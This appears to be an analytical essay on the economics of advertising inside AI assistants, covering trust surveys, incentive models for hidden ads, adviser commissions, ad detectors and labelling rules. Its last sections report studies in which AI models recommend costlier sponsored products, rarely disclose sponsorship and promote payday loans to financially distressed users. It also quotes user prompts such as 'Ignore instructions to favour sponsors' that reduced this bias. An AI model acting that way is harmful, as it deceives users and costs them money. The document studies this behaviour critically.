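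ChatGPT has kept growing since the ads began. It had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Its annualized ad revenue was $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Ads evidently have not driven away large numbers of users. But ChatGPT might have grown faster without them, and people can keep using an assistant while relying less on its recommendations.

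### What people say about ads and what they do

In late January 2026, shortly before ChatGPT's ads appeared, Ipsos polled 1,085 US adults about ads in AI search results. Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports that 63% agreed that ads would make them trust the results less. According to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*, 27% agreed strongly and 36% agreed somewhat. 24% disagreed.

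This result probably does not come from people's occasional tendency to agree with any statement in a survey. When Ipsos asked the same people whether ads would simplify shopping, 52% disagreed and 36% agreed.

There are better reasons to doubt that the 63% would act on their answer. Most had probably seen few ads in AI answers, so they were predicting their own reaction. Saying they would trust something less was also easier than leaving an assistant would be, especially for someone who relies on it every day and has no better free alternative. Chain Store Age's *Despite trust issues, consumer use of AI search grows* describes a survey of 1,008 US consumers in which seven in ten said they had used AI more for product searches over the past year. Yet 54% found it more helpful than ordinary search, down from 82% in 2025. These answers are also self-reported, but they suggest that use can rise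 while opinion falls.

Distrust can also change behaviour in ways that usage figures don't show. Someone who trusts an assistant less may still ask it for a hotel in Lisbon, then check the price on two other sites. The company would count one more conversation, even though the assistant had become less useful to that person. The book experiment also suggests that people who distrust ads in principle may not distrust an ad they fail to recognise. The Ipsos result is good evidence that people dislike the idea of ads in AI answers, but companies can't use it to estimate how much trust they would lose.

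### When showing no ads is the best choice

Showing no ads is best for a platform when the trust each ad would lose outweighs the revenue it would bring in. This has to be true of the most relevant ad and also of less relevant ads, which do more harm but may pay more. If it is true of every ad for a query, a harm charge would already leave the position empty. A ban on ads makes sense only if it is true of nearly all ads for nearly all queries, or if having any ads at all does harm that no single ad causes.

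A company whose only income is ads can't meet this condition. It would earn nothing without ads, so the lost trust can never cost it more than the ads bring in. Subscriptions change this by giving the company other income to lose. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, some of whom pay $20 a month, while the rest see ads that earn 20 cents a month each, about what ChatGPT's ads earned per weekly user just after Cyber Monday.

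| Paying users | Monthly subscription income | Monthly ad income | Share of subscriptions the company must lose before ads stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $200 | Not possible |
| 50 | $1,000 | $190 | 19% |
| 200 | $4,000 | $160 | 4% |

Perplexity gave up unusually little revenue by dropping ads. At the pace of the first seven weeks, a full year of ads would have brought in about $150,000, less than 0.5% of its 2024 revenue. Dropping the ads would have made financial sense if they had driven away even one paying customer in 200. The decision is therefore very weak evidence of how much trust ads destroy in general. A larger ad business would have been harder to give up, and Perplexity might have built one if it had admitted more advertisers.

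Subscription revenue gives a company a reason to ban ads only if ads put off people who pay or might have paid. Ads can also increase subscriptions, as on Pandora, where more ads led more people to buy the ad-free version. Which effect is larger probably depends on what people dislike about the ads. Someone who finds them annoying can pay to remove them, but someone who suspects that advertisers influence the answers has less reason to pay the same company for more answers.

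If most of the harm comes from having any ads at all, showing only a few is a poor compromise. The first ads do most of the damage to users' trust, and each later ad adds income with little further damage. The company should then show either no ads or many, and one that already shows some would have good reason to add more, as Anthropic predicts. If the harm instead comes mainly from irrelevant ads, a few relevant ones may be better than none or many.

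An experiment that shows ads to only some users could miss the first kind of harm, because the other users can still read in the news that the assistant has ads. As a rough alternative, OpenAI could use its gradual expansion to compare how often people acted on ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations before and after ads reached each country, with countries without ads as a control. This comparison would probably still understate the harm, because people in the control countries can also read about the ads.

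## What follows when users cannot tell an ad from advice

Ranking ads by relevance protects a company's future income only if users notice bad ads and become warier. Users who mistake a paid recommendation for ordinary advice do not become warier, so the company loses no future income by giving them a bad one. A small model with invented numbers shows how many users have to notice bad ads before the company has a reason to prefer a relevant ad.

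### How many users have to notice

Suppose an assistant has room for one in-answer ad. An irrelevant ad earns 8 cents per showing and a relevant one earns 5 cents, after allowing for how often users click. If a user notices that the irrelevant ad is paid promotion of no use to them, the company loses 10 cents in future income. The relevant ad causes no such loss. If d is the probability that a user notices, then:

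value of the irrelevant ad to the company = 8 − 10d cents

The company prefers the relevant ad only if this is less than 5 cents, which means that d has to be above 0.3.

Users who notice the irrelevant ad can ignore it. Suppose those who do not notice it lose 15 cents on average compared with what they would have gained from the relevant ad.

| Probability of noticing (d) | Value of the irrelevant ad to the company | Ad the company shows | Average loss to the user |
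|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 cents | Irrelevant | 15 cents |
| 0.1 | 7 cents | Irrelevant | 13.5 cents |
| 0.2 | 6 cents | Irrelevant | 12 cents |
| 0.4 | 4 cents | Relevant | None |

Users lose the most when the company has the least reason to care. A harm charge based on the company's future income does not solve this, because at a d of 0.1 the charge would be 1 cent and the irrelevant ad would still win by 7 cents to 5. A long experiment like Google's could measure that 1 cent perfectly without measuring the 13.5 cents that users lose.

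The threshold is the extra income from the irrelevant ad divided by the loss when someone notices it. If that loss were 30 cents, d would only have to exceed 0.1. If it were 2 cents, the company would choose the irrelevant ad even if everybody noticed.

In the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of people reported bias when the assistant promoted books without labels. This rate is below 0.3, but it is not an estimate of d. Because d counts only users who both recognise the promotion and see that the product is useless, it is lower than the detection rate for the same ad. But the promoted books fitted people's requests, and an off-topic product would probably stand out more.

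The company can also change d. At a d of 0.5, it would show the relevant ad and earn 5 cents. If it reworded the irrelevant ad so that only a fifth of users noticed, it would earn 6 cents. Hiding an ad can therefore earn more than replacing it with a relevant one. But persuasion in the book experiment worked much less well when the assistant had to hide it. If the rewording cut the irrelevant ad's immediate income from 8 cents to less than 7, the company would go back to the relevant ad.

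### When hidden ads come to light

Even if few users notice hidden ads, a journalist, a former employee or a court case could reveal them. Suppose the company expects exposure to cost 4 cents per hidden ad, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. At a d of 0.1, the irrelevant ad is now worth 3 cents and the relevant one 1 cent. The irrelevant ad still ranks higher, by 2 cents, because the expected cost of exposure is the same for both.

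The risk of exposure does matter when a company decides whether to hide its ads. If the relevant ad would earn 4 cents as a labelled card below the answer, the company should put it there. The risk is therefore an argument for disclosure or separation, not for a higher relevance weight. If the company insists on hiding its ads, a greater risk can even make matters worse by leaving only the irrelevant ad profitable. At an expected cost of 6 cents, the relevant ad loses money while the irrelevant one still makes 1 cent.

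In practice, some hidden ads may be slightly riskier for the company than others. An assistant that steered people into bad loans would cause more outrage than one that recommended decent hotels, and an odd recommendation is more likely to make someone investigate. Both risks give the company some reason to keep its hidden ads relevant. But the scandal might do the same damage however many ads the company had hidden, in which case hiding one more would do the company no further harm.

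Users who learn that an assistant sold some of its recommendations, but cannot tell which ones, have reason to doubt them all, including the unpaid ones. *In Google we trust?* (Burguet, Caminal and Ellman, 2014) makes a similar argument about search engines. People learn about a search engine from friends, the media and their own searches, and they remember a general impression rather than how reliable each type of result was. Unreliable results of one type can therefore put people off the whole service.

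Suspicion may also spread to rival assistants, because their answers look much the same whether or not anyone has paid. A rival that had never sold a recommendation would find this hard to prove. Users would then see little point in switching, so the guilty company would lose fewer of them, and its honest rivals would share the harm.

The evidence for these wider effects is indirect. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research showing that people examine a recommendation more closely once they know about a commercial motive. It also cites a 2026 finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by AI, relative to products recommended by humans. Some of the book buyers gave up their books after learning about the promotion. But these results do not show how much trust an assistant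 would lose after a real scandal, or for how long.

### Advice that buyers cannot check

Economists studied this kind of advice long before AI assistants existed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe how economists classify products by what buyers can find out about them. Buyers know what they are getting with ordinary goods such as petrol. They can inspect search goods such as clothes before paying, and they learn the quality of experience goods such as wine by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair may never learn that the garage replaced a working part.

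An assistant's advice can be a credence good, meaning that users cannot judge its quality even after following it, when the product it recommends is not. For example, a guest can judge a hotel after one night but does not learn about a better hotel that did not pay for placement.

Financial advisers raise the same problem when they earn commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. In Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, an adviser knows better than the customer which of two products is likely to suit. The adviser weighs the commissions against the personal cost of selling an unsuitable product, and recommends product A if the chance that it is the better match is at least:

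1/2 − (A's commission − B's commission) ÷ (2 × cost of an unsuitable sale)

When two products pay the same commission, the adviser recommends whichever is more likely to suit the customer. If product A pays $60 more than product B and an unsuitable sale costs the adviser $100, the adviser recommends A even when it has only a 20% chance of being the better match.

That cost can come from fines, conscience or reputation. In the reputation version, everyone can see after each sale whether the product suited the customer, and an adviser who sold the wrong one loses all future business. This restrains bias as long as the future business is valuable. An assistant with a billion users has a lot of future business to lose, but outsiders rarely see whether its recommendations were unsuitable. If only one bad recommendation in five were discovered, the expected cost in the example would fall from $100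 to $20, and the adviser would recommend A no matter how unlikely it was to suit the customer.

Competition can remove the bias in this model, because two equally efficient companies end up paying the same commission. It is less likely to remove the bias in an assistant's answers, because many good hotels will not buy ads, so nothing offsets the payments from those that do.

Inderst and Ottaviani's other paper from the same year, *How (not) to pay for advice*, distinguishes wary customers, who expect commissions to affect advice, from naive ones, who believe advice is unbiased. Naive customers pay nothing up front for advice but more for the product, and the provider pays the adviser some of the extra money. With wary customers, the provider and adviser can do better by charging a fee for advice, lowering the product's price and giving up secret commissions.

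Many customers seem to be naive. The paper cites a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of financial products in Europe. More than half thought that advisers or a provider's own staff gave completely independent advice. Only about 5% of those who bought through an adviser or broker said they had paid directly for the advice.

A free assistant with hidden ads resembles the naive case, because the advice seems to cost nothing but users pay for it through worse or more expensive purchases. The company has little reason to correct their mistake, since in the model even a monopolist earns more from customers who wrongly trust the advice. Competition protects naive customers somewhat by forcing companies to offer them a better deal.

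Commissions can also benefit wary customers, because they give an adviser a reason to find out whether a specialised product suits someone. Banning them could therefore make advice less informed. This is probably a smaller concern for an AI assistant, which can easily compare many products.

### Search engines that favour high margins

Burguet and colleagues cite a 1998 warning by Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". In the paper's model, the merchant that suits users best is not the one that makes the most money per sale. The search engine auctions one sponsored place and collects the merchants' profits through their bids, so it can gain by giving relevance less weight and letting the high-margin merchant sometimes win.

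People use the search engine less if they expect poor results, which limits the bias. With the figures from the earlier example, switching one search in a hundred from the 5-cent ad to the 8-cent ad raises average income from 5 cents to 5.03 cents, or 0.6%. The switch is profitable unless it drives away at least 0.6% of users. The incentive for bias is therefore strongest when the difference in margins is large and few users respond to the drop in quality.

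In Burguet and colleagues' model, people know how reliable the search engine is before they decide whether to use it. This assumption represents reputation, but they acknowledge that reliability is hard to observe. To judge it, users would have to know which results the search engine could have shown them. If users noticed only a tenth of any decline in quality, the search engine could introduce roughly ten times as much bias before losing the same number of users.

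### What buyers can learn from the product

A supporter of relevance-weighted ranking could reply that it prevents many bad purchases even if nobody recognises the ads. Someone planning a trip to Hawaii is unlikely to buy skin cream because the assistant mentions it. The ad gets few clicks, so a relevance weight of 1 lowers its ranking whether or not anyone loses trust. This does not justify a weight above 1, which would be justified only if irrelevant ads did lasting harm.

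Buyers can also learn from the product itself. Suppose coffee companies make $2 on each bag, and a customer buys ten bags if they like the coffee but only one if they don't. A company with good coffee can afford to pay up to $20 for a new customer, while a company with bad coffee can afford only $2. Their bids therefore reflect the quality of their coffee even if no customer suspects an ad. A mortgage lender usually gets no second sale from the same customer for years, so quality affects its bids much less.

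| Product | When the buyer can judge it | What a hidden ad can still cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes inspected in a shop | Before paying | Time, and better options never mentioned |
| Coffee | After the first bag | One bad bag, or too high a price for good coffee |
| A holiday hotel | During the stay | Most of the cost of a poor choice |
| Medical treatment | Perhaps never | Harm that continues unnoticed |

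The reply therefore works for products people can inspect before paying, and for cheap ones they buy often and can easily judge. Even then, they learn about the product, not the alternatives. They may also blame the coffee company for a bad bag of coffee and keep following the assistant's other recommendations.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 AI models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, so labelling an ad that a model reads does not by itself keep the answer independent. A patient who recovers cannot tell whether another drug would have worked better or cost less.

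### What labelling rules can do

The Federal Trade Commission's policy on deceptive ads already covers much hidden advertising in the US. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, prohibits search results that do not clearly disclose ads or payments for a higher ranking. An assistant that answers a question by recommending a hotel seems to fall under the same principle, though it answers in prose instead of a ranked list.

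Many countries require companies to disclose ads but do not require the disclosure to be prominent (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*). Some publishers use fine print or low-contrast labels, because ads that imitate articles work better when readers do not recognise them as ads.

Disclosure can still affect which ads a company chooses. In the detection model, a label that raised d from 0.2 to 0.4 would make the company switch to the relevant ad, even though most users would still not notice the irrelevant one. The label and warning in the book experiment raised the share of people who reported bias by about the same amount, but had little effect on what they chose. A weak label might therefore help users more by changing the company's ranking than by changing their own decisions. But this works only if the people who notice then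 trust the assistant less, which the experiment did not measure.

In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of competing commissions, disclosure reduces commissions because a company that pays more has to lower its price to customers who now give the recommendation less weight. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* explains that disclosure is good policy if a broker's future reputation does not matter, but that word of mouth and repeat business usually make it matter. When reputation already restrains the adviser, disclosure can cause harm by making it harder for the more efficient company to win sales. Hidden ads in an assistant are closer to the case where disclosure helps because, although users come back, they cannot warn their friends about a bias they never noticed.

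The model also assumes that customers draw the right conclusion from a disclosure. Inderst and Ottaviani quote a 2009 US Treasury report which warned that people may keep trusting a mortgage broker even after learning about a conflict of interest.

Some commercial influence involves no payment to the assistant's owner. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites research in which sellers gained market share among AI shopping agents by changing their product descriptions. Ad labels do not address this. For paid influence, regulators could inspect contracts and payment records as well as answers. A contract can show that a hotel paid for better treatment even if nothing in the answer reveals it, and this check does not depend on users suspecting anything.

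### Software that detects ads

Heineking and colleagues tested whether software can find ads that a language model has written into an answer. They trained detectors on answers from four AI search services, after other models had inserted ads into some of the answers. They then tried to evade the detectors with newer models and four advertising styles, each either open or covert and appealing to either emotion or reason.

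The best detector found at least 98.8% of the ads in every style. A much lighter detector, of a kind that could run on an ordinary phone, found 91% of ads like those in its training data but only 43% of covert ads written by newer models. This weakness matters because ad blockers would ideally run on users' own devices.

False alarms could also be a problem. Based on the reported figures, the best detector wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 answers without ads. That is a low rate, but if only one answer in a hundred contained an ad, nearly a fifth of the detector's warnings would be false. The detector was also less accurate at marking exactly which words belonged to an ad, which an ad blocker would need to do to remove the ad without deleting useful text.

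A more basic limitation is that the researchers inserted each ad into a finished answer and did not test answers that payment had influenced from the start. If a payment only changes which of two good hotels an assistant recommends, the paid answer may be identical to one the assistant sometimes gives without payment. No detector could then identify the paid answer from the text alone.

An ad detector that users had to install would mostly reach people already worried about ads, while one built into a browser would protect people who suspect nothing. Researchers could also run a detector on large samples of answers and publish what they found. Hidden ads would then be more likely to be exposed, which would give companies a stronger reason to label their ads or separate them from the answers.

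### Asking for a comparison table

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, found that most of the models they tested put a company's interests ahead of the user's in many situations. In 83% of tests, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. Users can protect themselves by changing how they ask.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In one test, a booking site's assistant had to help someone fly to Mumbai. It could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

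| Added request | Sponsored flight recommended, open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

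Maier and colleagues conclude that the last request removed the effect in every model. This slightly overstates the result, because one model still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time and two others 1% of the time. The table may also have contributed less than the paper's title suggests, because the request told the assistant to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and in the open-weight models that instruction worked almost as well without a table.

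The test was also easier than most real choices. The assistant's instructions already included both flights and their prices, so it only had to list them. An assistant that searches for flights itself could leave the cheapest one out of its table. Price is also a poor guide to products that differ in quality, such as hotels or medical treatments.

Limiting commissions might not have helped much either. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded mainly to the user's wealth, unlike the adviser in Inderst and Ottaviani's model.

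Asking for a comparison helps only users who know to do it. Someone could ask for a table out of habit, without suspecting a particular ad, but people who fully trust the assistant have little reason to. GPT-4o gave users little warning, clearly disclosing the sponsorship only 29% of the time when it brought up a sponsored flight after the user had asked to book a different one.

The requests may offer the least protection to the people who need it most. In another test, the researchers told an assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive short-term loans, and a user then described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues did not try the comparison request here, but a table of payday lenders would not have helped someone who should not take out a payday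 loan much. A ban on promoting these loans to people in financial distress would protect them even if they did not suspect an ad.
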